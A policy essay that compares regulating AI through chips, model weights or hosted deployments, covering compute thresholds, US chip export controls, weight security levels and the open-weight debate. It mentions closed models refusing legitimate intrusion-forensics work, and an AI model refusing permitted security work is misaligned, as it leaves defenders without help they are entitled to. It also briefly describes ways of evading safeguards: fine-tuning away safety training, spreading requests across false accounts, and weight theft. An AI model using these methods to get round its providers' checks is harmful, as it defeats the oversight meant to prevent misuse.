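# Should AI Regulation Attach to Chips, Model Weights or Running Deployments?

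## What can be regulated: the chip, the weights and the running model

AI regulation is the laws and official orders that governments use to try to limit the harm artificial intelligence can do. Much of it concerns particular uses, such as hiring or lending. A newer part concerns the most capable general-purpose models, usually called frontier models, which a few companies build at great expense. Lawmakers fear that people will use these models to break into computer networks or make biological weapons, and that the models will act in ways nobody intended.

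A rule against these dangers can apply to three main parts of the technology. Chips do the arithmetic, both when a developer trains a model and when someone runs it. The weights are the file of numbers that training produces, and anyone with that file and enough chips can run the model. The running model is the program on a server that answers users' questions or carries out tasks for them. A government can instead regulate what people do with AI, or the companies that make it.

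The choice of what to regulate depends partly on values, such as how much a society prizes open research. It also depends on who has the object, whether an outsider can see it, how easily someone can copy it, and whether anyone can take it back. The answers vary because AI is a stack of separate components controlled by different parties with competing interests, as *Unbundling AI Openness* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2026) describes it.

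### From the factory to the answer

A hypothetical model has 1 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up its weights, and is trained on 20 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). It uses only 100 billion of its parameters for each token, a design engineers call a mixture of experts. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that this design is appealing because the amount of computation depends only on these active parameters, although the machine must still hold all 1 trillion in memory. Real models use the same design. *Kimi K3*, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, activates 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters. The largest model in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from another Chinese developer, activates 49 billion of 1.6 trillion.

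The path starts with chips. According to *Governance Targets*, by the French AI safety centre CeSIA, the American company Nvidia designs most of the specialised chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures the most advanced ones, and TSMC needs machines from ASML in the Netherlands. Developers buy the chips or rent time on them from cloud companies. A chip is a physical object that is sold and delivered. Its owner can resell or smuggle it but cannot duplicate it, and officials who find it can seize it. But they cannot tell what it is used for by looking at it, and the research group Epoch AI estimates that most AI compute probably does not go to frontier AI.

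In training, the developer runs text through the model and keeps adjusting the parameters so that the predictions of the next token improve. Epoch AI's *Estimation* sets out the usual way to count the work, which is 6 × active parameters × tokens. Each active parameter costs two operations, a multiplication and an addition, as a token passes forward through the model, and about four more as the correction passes back. For the example model:

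6 × 10^11 × 2 × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^25 operations

A chip with a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second sustains 4 × 10^14 when it works at 40 percent of its peak, which is within the 30 to 50 percent that Epoch AI gives as typical for large runs. Ten thousand such chips together sustain 4 × 10^18 operations a second and finish the job in 3 million seconds, or roughly 35 days.

That is a large undertaking for most organisations but a modest one for the leading laboratories. The largest training run in Epoch AI's summary of its findings, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 operations, some forty times as many as the example model. Lee (2025) calculated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that, by December 2025, one site could complete more than 20 such runs in a month. GPT-4 needed more compute than the example model does, so training the example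 model would occupy such a site for less than a day and a half.

CeSIA regards electricity use as the most reliable outward sign of a run, since frontier runs often draw hundreds of megawatts. The example run draws only about 14 megawatts, assuming 700 watts for each chip and Epoch AI's allowances for servers and cooling, so it could pass for one tenant's share of a big data centre. Counting the operations from outside is even harder. When a developer discloses little, Epoch AI gives its estimates a margin of error of about a factor of 31 in either direction. An official with no right to see the developer's records could therefore confuse a run of 10^25 operations with one of 10^26.

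Those 35 days produce a file small enough to fit on a single drive. At one byte per parameter, the weights take up 1 terabyte, and a connection of one gigabit a second can transfer them in a little over two hours. Developers can also store parameters in less than a byte each. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, gives the size of Kimi K3's published weights as 1.56 terabytes, although the model has nearly three times as many parameters as the example.

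A regulator's options for controlling the file depend mostly on whether the developer publishes it. The developer may keep it private and offer a hosted model, which runs on servers the provider controls and gives users answers but not the weights. A developer who publishes the file creates an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and modify, and deleting the developer's own copy would not affect the downloaded ones. Moonshot AI published Kimi K3 this way in July 2026, and Yicai's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* reported that developers could retrain the model and run it on their own machines.

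Running the model takes far fewer chips than training it. The server has to hold the full terabyte in memory, and eight Nvidia H200 chips, at 141 gigabytes each, have just enough room. Processing each token takes about 2 × 10^11 operations, since running the model requires only the forward pass. A 1,000-token answer needs about half a second of one chip's time, counting only the arithmetic. The model would have to process 60 trillion tokens before running it had used as much computation as training it.

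The last stage is the exchange of prompts (what the user types) and answers. A provider can log both, tie them to an account and refuse to reply. When a user runs an open-weight model on a private machine, nobody else sees the prompts or answers. A rival can also collect a model's answers and use them to train another model. This practice, called distillation, copies part of the original model's ability without access to its weights.

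| Object | Who usually holds it | Can an outsider see it? | Can someone copy it? | Can anyone take it back? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | Cloud company or developer | At the sale, and in large data centres; less easily after a resale | No | Yes, if officials can find it |
| Training run | Developer, often on a cloud company's chips | In part, through power use and chip purchases | Only with similar chips, data and skill | Officials can halt it before it ends |
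| Weights file | Developer; after publication, anyone | Not while it is private | Yes, in hours | Only while the developer controls every copy |
| Hosted model | Provider | Users see answers; the provider sees the rest | Not without the weights, though distillation copies part of its ability | Yes, the provider can switch it off |
| Prompt and answer | User and provider, or the user alone | Only if the provider keeps and shares logs | Yes, as text | No |

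Several parties can be involved with the same model. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) distinguishes the developer who trains it, the deployer who serves it, the user who queries it and the fine-tuner who later retrains it, because each can defeat a different safeguard. Deployment means running a model to do any kind of work, including internal deployment, in which a developer uses a model it has not released.

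### Target and trigger

The target of a rule is what it binds: a chip, a set of weights, a running model, a use or a company. The trigger is the test that decides whether the rule applies. A law can use computing power to decide who is covered and still bind only the company's conduct. People often confuse the target with the trigger because so many AI laws mention computing power.

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models that took more than 10^26 operations to train, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, reproduced in the legal database AGORA). The heavier duties fall on large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and follow it, describe how they secure unreleased weights, and report certain accidents to the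 state within 15 days. The law imposes no duties concerning chips and requires no licence to train or release a model.

The same training-compute threshold can also determine which model weights are controlled. An export control requires a government licence before an item or technology goes to a foreign country or person. Under *§ 734.13 Export*, a regulation of the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States also counts as an export, known as a deemed export. In January 2025 BIS issued a rule that tightened controls on advanced chips and placed new ones on the weights of certain closed models. The rule identified those models by training compute, again at 10^26 operations, but it restricted the movement of the weights file. The next administration abandoned the rule that May.

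*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) concedes that a capability test would be a more direct trigger than compute for rules concerned with what models can do. But developers can forecast compute before training starts, whereas they often discover capabilities only after training or even after deployment. Compute is still a rough proxy for capability, and the Institute for Law & AI, in *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, would use it only as a filter that prompts closer scrutiny.

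Whether a model near a legal threshold exceeds it can depend on which computing is counted. The European Union presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, and the example model is just above that threshold. By the same formula, DeepSeek's largest V4 model, with 33 trillion training tokens, took about 9.7 × 10^24 operations, which is just below it. But the formula covers only the first and longest phase of training. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, cite industry estimates that later phases use 10 to 20 percent of the total, and even 10 percent would put DeepSeek's model above the threshold. They also ask whether to count failed runs and the computing used to generate artificial training data.

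These difficulties are a reason to change what triggers the rule, but they don't determine what it should regulate. Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer a trigger based on a company's annual spending on AI research. But they accept that a statute could keep the 10^26 test and still regulate all of a developer's conduct, including things that can't be learned from a model's properties, such as how the company vets its staff.

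### When a rule works

A rule is enforceable if an authority can detect a breach, identify who committed it, stop it and undo it. Undoing a breach means restoring the situation before it, for instance by recovering a smuggled chip, but doesn't include repairing harm done with the chip in the meantime. Any of the four steps can fail on its own. If someone copies the example model's weights, investigators may find the transfer in the developer's logs and even identify the culprit, but nobody can be sure of deleting every copy.

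Enforcement is not enough if wrongdoers have another easy route. A rule holds up against a risk if the harm cannot easily happen without the thing the rule regulates. Almost every rule has some way round it, so what matters is how hard that way is to take. Suppose a rule keeps a group from acquiring more than 100 of the chips in the example. Training the model would then take the group about nine and a half years, so the rule holds up well against the risk that the group trains it. But if the group can download the finished weights, it needs only enough chips to hold them in memory, and the limit of 100 makes no difference.

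CeSIA proposes a similar standard, under which a good target is measurable, controllable and meaningful. The first two are parts of enforceability. A target is meaningful, in CeSIA's sense, if it shapes what AI systems can do. Holding up is a stricter requirement than being meaningful, because chips shape what a model can do, but a limit on them may still miss the person who does the damage.

The answer depends on the risk, then, and five cases cover most of what lawmakers worry about. In terms of the example model they are:

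1. Misuse of a hosted model. A customer uses the model for a cyberattack, say, while the weights stay on the provider's servers. The customer may disguise the purpose of each request or, as Ansari notes, spread the requests over many false accounts.

2. Misuse of downloaded weights. The developer has published the file and someone runs it on private chips for the same attack. That person can also retrain the model. Ansari finds that fine-tuning removes the safeguards inside a model, while those on the surrounding platform can survive, but a private machine has no such platform unless its owner builds one.

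3. Theft of weights by a state. A foreign intelligence service copies the unpublished file and so obtains the result of the training run without needing 10,000 chips. California's law requires developers to describe how they guard against this. It treats the theft itself as a reportable "critical safety incident" only if death or bodily injury results.

4. A rival state training its own model. The rival's developers use their own data and whatever chips they can get, and no weights cross a border. DeepSeek, by its own account, trails the leading models by about three to six months. Ball and Ramakrishnan add a variant in which the rival steals an algorithmic secret, a better method of training, and builds a powerful model with that.

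5. Harm from a model that its developer runs before release. There is no customer and no publication. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer that sets an unreleased model to trade on the financial markets, where the danger depends on the company's other systems and staff as much as on the model. SB 53 defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, which leaves this case out, and so it deals with internal use separately: large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from such use, by default every three months.

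## The case for regulating chips

A limit on chips takes effect before there is a model for anyone to misuse, steal or publish. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), by nineteen authors from OpenAI, universities and policy institutes, first made this argument in full. It starts from the three technical inputs to a model: data, algorithms and computing power, or compute. Data and algorithms cost almost nothing to copy once they are public, whereas every chip has to be manufactured.

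Supporters of chip regulation expect governments to regulate running models as well, but they doubt that such rules can prevent the worst harms. One copy of a model needs so few chips that no regulator could reliably find every copy, and a criminal group running a stolen one has little reason to fear a fine. If a model designs a pathogen and the design circulates, controlling the model can no longer prevent the harm, even if only the developer's own staff ever used it.

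The case for regulating chips depends on powerful models requiring many of them. Sastry and colleagues report that the compute used to train notable models doubled about every six months from 2010, and grew 350-million-fold in 13 years. Over the same period, performance per dollar took two years or more to double. Developers made up the difference by spending more and building larger clusters, which are hard to hide.

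### Four properties

Sastry and colleagues argue that compute is detectable because large clusters need land, cooling and a grid connection. Amazon's cloud business announced a cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips, which would draw more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling. Only about 140 data centres above 100 megawatts existed in 2023. Sastry and colleagues accept that finding a data centre doesn't reveal what runs inside, and propose that owners report how customers use the machines.

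Compute is also excludable, meaning that whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, by unplugging it if necessary. A cloud company, for example, can cut off a customer. A chip running one job is also unavailable for another, whereas any number of people can use copies of the same file at once.

Chips are easy to quantify. Officials can count them and multiply by their rated speed to get an upper limit on what the owner can train. There is no comparable way to measure a research team's talent.

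The fourth property, a concentrated supply chain, makes the other three easier to exploit. Making advanced chips requires lithography machines that use extreme ultraviolet light to print circuit patterns on silicon. Only ASML makes these machines, which took decades and billions of dollars to develop. Very few firms own the factories that use them. In 2020 TSMC had about 90 percent of the contract market for the most advanced chips, and Samsung had the rest. Nvidia's share of data-centre graphics chips, the kind that most AI developers use, was above 90 percent when Sastry and colleagues wrote. A rule that binds a few sellers therefore affects nearly every buyer, and a buyer who is refused cannot quickly find another source.

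China's difficulty making AI chips shows how much chip-making equipment matters. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimated that the AI chips China makes in 2026 would have only 1 to 2 percent of the total computing power of those the United States makes. The estimate assumes that the United States and its allies keep restricting lithography and other chip-making equipment. Without that restriction, a ban on selling finished chips would probably become much less effective within a few years.

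Sastry and colleagues rate trained models lower than compute on every criterion except concentration. Few companies can make a frontier model, but a finished model is hard to detect and measure.

### Seeing, allocating and enforcing

The paper describes three things governments can do with these properties. The first is to see who can train large models. An October 2023 executive order required American companies to report the location and capacity of large clusters and to notify the government before the biggest training runs. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Cloud providers could also check the identity of large customers, as banks do, and chipmakers could record each sale in an international registry.

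Legal training-compute thresholds apply the same idea to individual models. On its 10,000 chips, the example model passes the European Union's threshold of 10^25 operations after 29 days and would need about 289 days to reach California's threshold of 10^26. EU law relies on developers to work this out in advance. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold, but may argue that the model poses no systemic risk.

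The second use is allocation, or deciding who gets capacity. Governments already subsidise computing for universities and deny chips to rivals. Sastry and colleagues also consider a reserve, run somewhat like an independent central bank, that could slow the whole field. In their example, the reserve gives buyers half of what they ordered and holds the other half for at least six months. They say society rarely gives policymakers such sweeping power, and they leave open whether anyone should have it.

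Third, regulators could use access to chips to enforce rules. A regulator could require a cloud company to shut down a dangerous model, or block chip sales to a developer that breaks safety rules. Such a rule would regulate the developer's conduct, with loss of access to chips as the penalty.

The authors disagree about which of these measures they would want. They warn that a central record of who is training what would attract spies, and that a corrupt government could abuse control over compute. They propose exempting small users and imposing controls in advance only for risks grave enough to justify them.

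### The American export line

The main working example of allocation is the American export control on chips for China. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), a chip needs a licence if its total processing performance is 4,800 or more. This score is the chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits used to store each number it works with. Numbers with fewer bits are quicker to process but less precise. A chip that performs 600 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers scores 4,800, as does one that performs 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers. If a chip's score differs between formats, the highest counts.

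Nvidia designed the H20 for China as a slower relative of the H100. With the 8-bit speeds that IFP gives, the two scores are:

H100: 1,979 × 8 = 15,832

H20: 296 × 8 = 2,368

The H100 has more than three times the threshold score and the H20 about half.

A second test covers some weaker chips. It uses performance density, which is the score divided by the area of the chip's processor in square millimetres. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition of Semiconductor Equipment* that the test keeps buyers from combining many small chips to match one restricted chip. A data-centre chip that scores at least 2,400 needs a licence if its density is at least 1.6, and one that scores at least 1,600 needs a licence if its density is at least 3.2. The H20 scores 2,368, so the 1.6 limit doesn't apply to it. Its processor measures about 814 square millimetres,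 which gives it a density of 2.9, below the 3.2 limit.

The score ignores memory. When a chip runs a model, it usually spends more time fetching weights from memory than doing arithmetic. IFP's *The H20 Problem* found that the H20 was 20 percent faster than the H100 at this work. So the threshold restricted training capacity but allowed a chip well suited to serving users. In 2025 the US government required a licence for the H20 as well, then said it would approve sales. Chinese regulators banned imports of the chip, apparently to help domestic chipmakers.

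### From the 2022 ban to the H200 licences

The controls began on 7 October 2022 with a rule on advanced chips, supercomputers and chip-making equipment. BIS justified the rule by saying that such computing could help China build weapons and surveillance systems. At first the rule covered a chip only if it was fast and could exchange data quickly with other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, which had roughly the H100's speed but slower links. The October 2023 revision closed this loophole by dropping the connection-speed test, as the National Law Review noted. It also extended the controls to more countries and to companies anywhere with a Chinese parent. License applications for China faced a presumption of denial. A short-lived rule of January 2025 would have extended chip licensing to most of the world.

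On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, an H100 with more and faster memory, and that AMD could sell its MI325X. According to JD Supra, the government would take a 25 percent fee. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the change into effect on 15 January, replacing the presumption of denial with case-by-case review if an application meets these terms:

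- The chip scores below 21,000, has memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, and was already on sale in the United States.
- Exports will not delay American orders or take factory capacity from them.
- Shipments of the product to China and Macau stay at or below half of those to American customers.
- An independent American laboratory tests samples before export.
- The buyer screens its own customers, and the exporter lists remote users from China, Russia, Iran and several other countries.
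- The sale does not breach the existing bans on military and other prohibited users.

The H200 qualifies because it has the same score as the H100. Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, does not qualify. Its GB300 performs 15,000 trillion operations a second on 4-bit numbers, which gives it a score of 60,000. The memory limit also partly fixes the omission that the H20 exposed.

The US approved far more AI chips for export to China than companies delivered. House records show licences for more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026, all marked as approved but not shipped (EconoTimes, *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China*, 2026). In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress that the quantity shipped was "trivial" (ChinaTechNews.com, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite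 approvals*, 2026). By then, China was rationing the chips itself. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent in August. Each company's US allowance was understood to be up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside mainland China.

Sales then grew to $2.4 billion in the quarter that ended on 25 October, before Nvidia stopped shipping. Nvidia announced the halt on 17 November, a day after Washington issued new export restrictions, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that the company gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent.

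Licensing decisions depend heavily on who reviews the applications. *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a report that Kessler had pushed staff to approve licences, sometimes over the objections of other agencies. A numerical threshold can be crude, but it leaves an official less room to push approvals through.

The quantities matter because an H200 working on 16-bit numbers is about as fast as the chip in the example. At the same 40 percent of peak speed, 100,000 H200s would train the example model in three and a half days and reach 10^26 operations in 29 days. IFP estimated that, of the AI computing power produced in 2026, the United States would have 21 to 49 times as much as China if there were no exports and no smuggling. Unlimited H200 sales would cut that advantage to between 6.7 times and near parity.

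Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November 2026, objected that the controls gave up a large market and hurt the American industry. Many opponents add that the controls push China to build its own chips. IFP replies that China will pursue self-sufficiency whatever the US sells it, and that Chinese factories cannot meet demand, so imports add to China's total supply. James reported that domestic chips had come to dominate the Chinese market by August. That fits either side's account, since a protected industry can dominate a market without supplying enough for it.

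### Controls built into the chip

A licence governs where a chip goes but does little to control how its owner uses it afterwards. Sastry and colleagues discuss controls built into the hardware. One would let chips exchange data at full speed within an authorised group but only slowly with chips outside it, so the owner could run models but not join thousands of chips for training. Another is a digital licence, stored on a small secure processor, that the regulator would renew periodically. If it lapsed, the chip would slow down or stop. A third would divide the power to start a very large training run among several parties, and a fourth would have the chip keep a tamper-resistant log of its work for inspectors.

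The paper calls the enforcement devices "highly speculative". It also warns that an attacker who gained control of an off switch could disable a country's data centres.

Some of the technology needed to regulate chips already exists. The cryptography for digital licences and signed logs is established, and cloud companies already use software to enforce rules on their customers. The H800 was sold commercially with restricted links between chips, although the restriction did not limit how many chips an owner could connect. The closest existing example of such a limit may be Nvidia's Hopper-generation switch. IFP notes that Nvidia once advertised the switch as joining 256 chips and now advertises it for eight, and speculates that the company disabled the larger groups in firmware, the software built into the device. IFP also thinks Chinese engineers might be able to restore the larger groups,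 so a cap of this kind might not be reliable.

The January 2026 rule requires none of these devices. The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would require a way to verify where exported chips are. But Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the Commerce Department could choose periodic audits instead of anything inside the chip.

### Why a treaty would count chips

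Arms-control agreements usually depend on inspectors being able to check compliance. Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison argued in 2023 that AI is poorly suited to such agreements because it is digital, whereas nuclear weapons are physical objects that inspectors can count. Sastry and colleagues cite this objection and reply that at least the chips are physical objects.

Suppose a treaty forbids training runs above 10^26 operations, and an inspector finds 10,000 of the example chips at a site. Together the chips perform at most 10^19 operations a second, a speed no real run sustains, so they would need at least 116 days to reach the limit. The inspector can work this out without seeing any code or weights. Visiting every three months would be enough to police the site, provided the inspector checked each time that the chips had not been working on the same run since before the previous visit.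 An inspector could not make a comparable calculation from a count of researchers or a list of published algorithms.

Confirming that there are no other sites is harder. The proposed registry would use an identifier that is difficult to forge to track each chip from the factory through every resale. A government could hide a data centre underground, but it would still need chips, and Sastry and colleagues think a secret factory could hardly make any near the leading edge. Inspectors would also have to account for the chips sold before the registry began.

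Counting chips would not be enough at large sites, which have legitimate work to do but can exceed the limit within days. Inspectors would have to distinguish training from serving users. They could look at internet traffic, because serving users requires it constantly while training mostly reads data stored on site. They could also use signed logs to check how much computing went into each run without seeing the model, much as nuclear inspectors have sought ways to confirm that a warhead is genuine without learning its design. A treaty that covered the largest data centres would depend on these methods, which are still immature.

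Control over the supply of chips could also give states a reason to join an international system of AI regulation. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes that countries be allowed to import advanced chips only if an international agency has certified their domestic rules. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty makes a similar offer of civilian technology to states that accept inspections. The incentive would be strongest for countries that cannot make their own chips, and would weaken for China as its chip factories improve.

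## The case for controlling weights, and the case for leaving publication free

Someone who obtains a model's finished weights no longer needs most of the chips that produced them. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, starts from this point. A rival who wants to reproduce a frontier model's weights needs computing power, training data and good methods, but a thief needs only enough chips to run the copy and a description of the model's architecture, the structure into which the parameters fit. The thief might be able to infer the architecture from the weights.

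Running a stolen or published model costs far less than training one. RAND cites estimates of $78 million for training GPT-4 and less than half a cent per 1,000 tokens for running a model. At those prices, a thief could process more than 15 trillion tokens before spending as much as the developer spent on training. Running costs also fall quickly. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a Stanford estimate that the cost of running a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold in the two years to October 2024. A group that can't afford to run a stolen or published model today may be able to soon.

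Publication is also irreversible. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists what a company can do while it hosts a model: watch for abuse, limit a customer's requests, cut the customer off, update the safeguards or withdraw the model. Once someone downloads the weights, the company can do none of this to that copy. The new holder can strip out the safeguards, connect the model to other software and pass on the result without the developer's knowledge. Because a developer can delay publication but cannot undo it, supporters of control infer that any check has to come before publication.

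These arguments support two separate policies. The first is a duty to guard unpublished weights against theft, which mostly requires developers to do better at something they already want to do. The second is a limit on publishing weights, which restricts developers who want to give them away. Someone can favour the first and oppose the second, and the public debate is almost entirely about the second.

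### Guarding weights against theft

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior employees of frontier AI companies. They identified 38 distinct ways to steal weights, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the RAND report. They then estimated which methods each of five classes of attacker could carry out, and defined a security level to match each class.

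| Level | Attacker it should stop | What it demands, in outline |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Basic precautions, such as access controls and software updates |
| SL2 | Professional hackers who make moderate or untargeted attempts | Standard corporate security, applied thoroughly |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and the company's own staff | Few copies, few people with access, and interfaces through which staff can use the weights but not copy them |
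| SL4 | Routine operations by the most capable cyber organisations, chiefly state agencies | Much stricter isolation of the machines, and protection of the weights even while chips are using them |
| SL5 | The same organisations when the theft is a top priority | Isolated networks, specially built hardware and physical limits on how fast data can leave |

The limit on outgoing data works because a model's weights are much larger than its answers. If the only outgoing connection carried one megabit a second instead of one gigabit, copying the example model's terabyte of weights would take about three months instead of two hours, but the connection could still carry roughly 30,000 tokens of text a second. RAND considers weights easier to secure than architecture partly because of their size, since an engineer can memorize an architecture. But commercial models have to stay online for customers,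 which makes it hard to isolate the machines that run them.

AI companies don't publish a RAND security level for themselves, as a speaker notes in *Security*, a talk hosted by the research group FAR.AI. Anthropic said in 2025 that it had adopted a standard, ASL-3, that should stop most attackers from stealing weights. An outside assessment, *Closing the AI Security Gap*, put the frontier companies at about SL3 in 2026, which is too low to stop a state. It also describes a breach that April, in which unauthorised users reached Anthropic's unreleased Mythos Preview model through a contractor's access. The breach is weak evidence about weight theft, because using a model through someone else's account is much easier than copying its weights, but it shows how much a company's security depends on its suppliers.

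The companies' plans are not much more reassuring. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, found provisions on weight security in eleven companies' policies, as it reports in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. But *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, which reviewed what several of these companies promised, found that only Anthropic said it aimed to protect weights from states, and judged that Anthropic was not on course to do so in time. Google DeepMind's plans stopped at SL4, which it reserved for AI that could fully automate AI research. OpenAI intended to write its standard later. Researchers published a first *SL5 Standard for AI Security* only in 2026.

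A legal duty to reach SL3 would therefore change little at the leading companies, while a duty to reach SL5 would require protections that nobody has yet shown to work at a commercial AI company. Even SL5 would not stop a rival state from stealing a better training method, which is the variant Ball and Ramakrishnan describe. A later RAND report finds this know-how far harder to contain than weights because it is spread across code, documents, conversations and people's heads.

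None of this applies to a published model. RAND left such models out of its study because securing one copy is pointless when anyone can download another.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

The United States came closest to a general control on weights in January 2025, when BIS issued the short-lived *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule extended chip licensing, revised a programme for approved data centres and placed the first export control on model weights, as Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking* explains.

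The new control, which exporters could look up under classification number 4E091, covered the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A company would have needed a licence, or one of the rule's exceptions, to send these weights to a data centre abroad. The example model falls well short of that threshold, but Grok 4, which xAI released after the government had abandoned the rule, would have exceeded it.

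BIS exempted published weights from its controls, whatever their training compute, as Akin Gump's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion* notes. It reasoned that the economic and social benefits of letting developers publish weights outweighed the risks at the time. It also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open-weight model, since a foreign government could download something better.

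Under the exemption, a company whose model exceeded the threshold might have needed a licence to send the weights to one foreign data centre, but none to post them on the internet for everyone. This was consistent with American export law, which generally leaves published information alone. The rule was meant to keep secret weights from leaking to rival states, not to prevent the misuse of models that developers chose to give away. The exemption could in principle have encouraged a developer to publish in order to escape licensing, although few companies would give away a product worth billions just to avoid applying for a licence.

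Companies never had to comply. Most of the requirements were due to take effect on 15 May 2025, after a 120-day delay, but shortly before then the new administration announced that it was rescinding the rule. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, BIS told its officials not to enforce it and promised a replacement. The formal repeal took much longer. *BIS Sends AI Action Plan Final Rule to OMB* (2026) reported that BIS sent the White House a final rule for review in February 2026, and that its published agenda had listed rescinding only "portions" of the original. Since nobody applied for a licence under 4E091, the episode gives no evidence about whether such a control would work.

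### The case for leaving publication free

The dispute over publication intensified in July 2026, when Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 and American officials considered restricting Chinese open-weight models. On 24 July, a group of technology companies led by Nvidia and Microsoft issued a letter defending open weights (Fortune, 2026). By 2 August it had 235 signatories (Willison, *Open letters about AI development*, 2026), including Meta, Amazon, IBM and the Linux Foundation. Google and OpenAI joined over the first weekend, while Anthropic stayed out (Axios, *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*, 2026).

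OpenAI's signature was somewhat surprising because, two days before the letter appeared, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) had reported that both companies were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. It also noted that companies selling closed models stand to gain from closer government scrutiny of open ones, and critics such as David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, warned of rules that favor incumbents. Many of the signatories have a commercial interest too. Nvidia sells the chips that run open models, and Microsoft and Amazon rent out such chips. These interests are a reason to be suspicious of both camps, but they don't show which is right.

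Microsoft's letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), first argues that open weights widen access. A university or a small company can build on an advanced model without paying to train one, and can reserve the most expensive hosted models for the hardest problems. The letter also argues that publication increases competition, because any firm with servers can offer the same model and so has to compete on price. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) provides some evidence for this. It cites research on one online marketplace, where the shares of open and closed models shifted with their relative price and capability, as one would expect if customers treat them as substitutes.

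Publishing weights also benefits privacy, because an organisation that runs a model on its own machines doesn't have to send confidential text to a provider. A provider also can't withdraw the model or change it without warning. The law firm Mishcon de Reya mentions sensitive data, regulated work and authorised security testing as uses for open models. The privacy benefit depends on holding the weights, because a hosted service has to receive the text even if it promises confidentiality.

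The letter also argues that open models are safer because more people can examine them. Thousands of researchers can study a published model and suggest safeguards, whereas a company with a closed model can overlook faults that outsiders cannot find. The signatories point to open-source software, which has often proved more secure than secret code. The comparison is only partly sound, because users of open-source software can protect themselves by installing a fix once programmers have written one. If researchers find a way to make a published model help with an attack, the attacker can keep using the old copy. Public study does improve later models, and it helps defenders know what to expect.

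Some also argue that defenders need open models because attackers already have advanced AI. Closed models sometimes refuse legitimate security work, because a request to analyse an intrusion can look like a request to carry one out. The Next Web reported that when intruders breached Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, an open model did the forensic work after closed tools had refused. One case can't show whether attackers or defenders gain more from open models overall, but it does show that refusals can hinder defenders, and a government would make this problem worse by leaving them dependent on a few providers.

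The argument from national independence matters most outside the United States and China. Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, cites a survey that found public cloud data centres in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered the graphics chips that AI needs. The United States has about three-quarters of the computing power in the world's large AI clusters, and China has about 15 percent. Most countries can't train a frontier model, so they can either adapt a published one or rent a foreign service. Gomes acknowledges that services keep getting cheaper but argues that renting even a cheap foreign service leaves a country dependent on the service's owner.

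He mainly argues that restricting open weights would displace risk rather than reduce it, because users would turn to unauthorised tools or to providers beyond the reach of Western regulators, and governments would see less of what was happening. He cites chip smuggling and a survey in which 69 percent of organisations knew or suspected that employees were using banned AI tools. Both are evidence that people evade restrictions, but neither involves a limit on publishing weights. The incentives may also differ, since someone who wants a translation tool can use an older open model. A limit on the most capable releases might therefore push few ordinary users towards illicit tools.

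His argument about safeguards is stronger. Researchers removed the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, by fine-tuning it on ten examples through OpenAI's own paid service for under 20 cents. Keeping a model's weights secret is therefore not enough to protect its safeguards if the provider lets customers retrain it. But the provider can inspect the training examples and end the service, which nobody can do with a downloaded copy.

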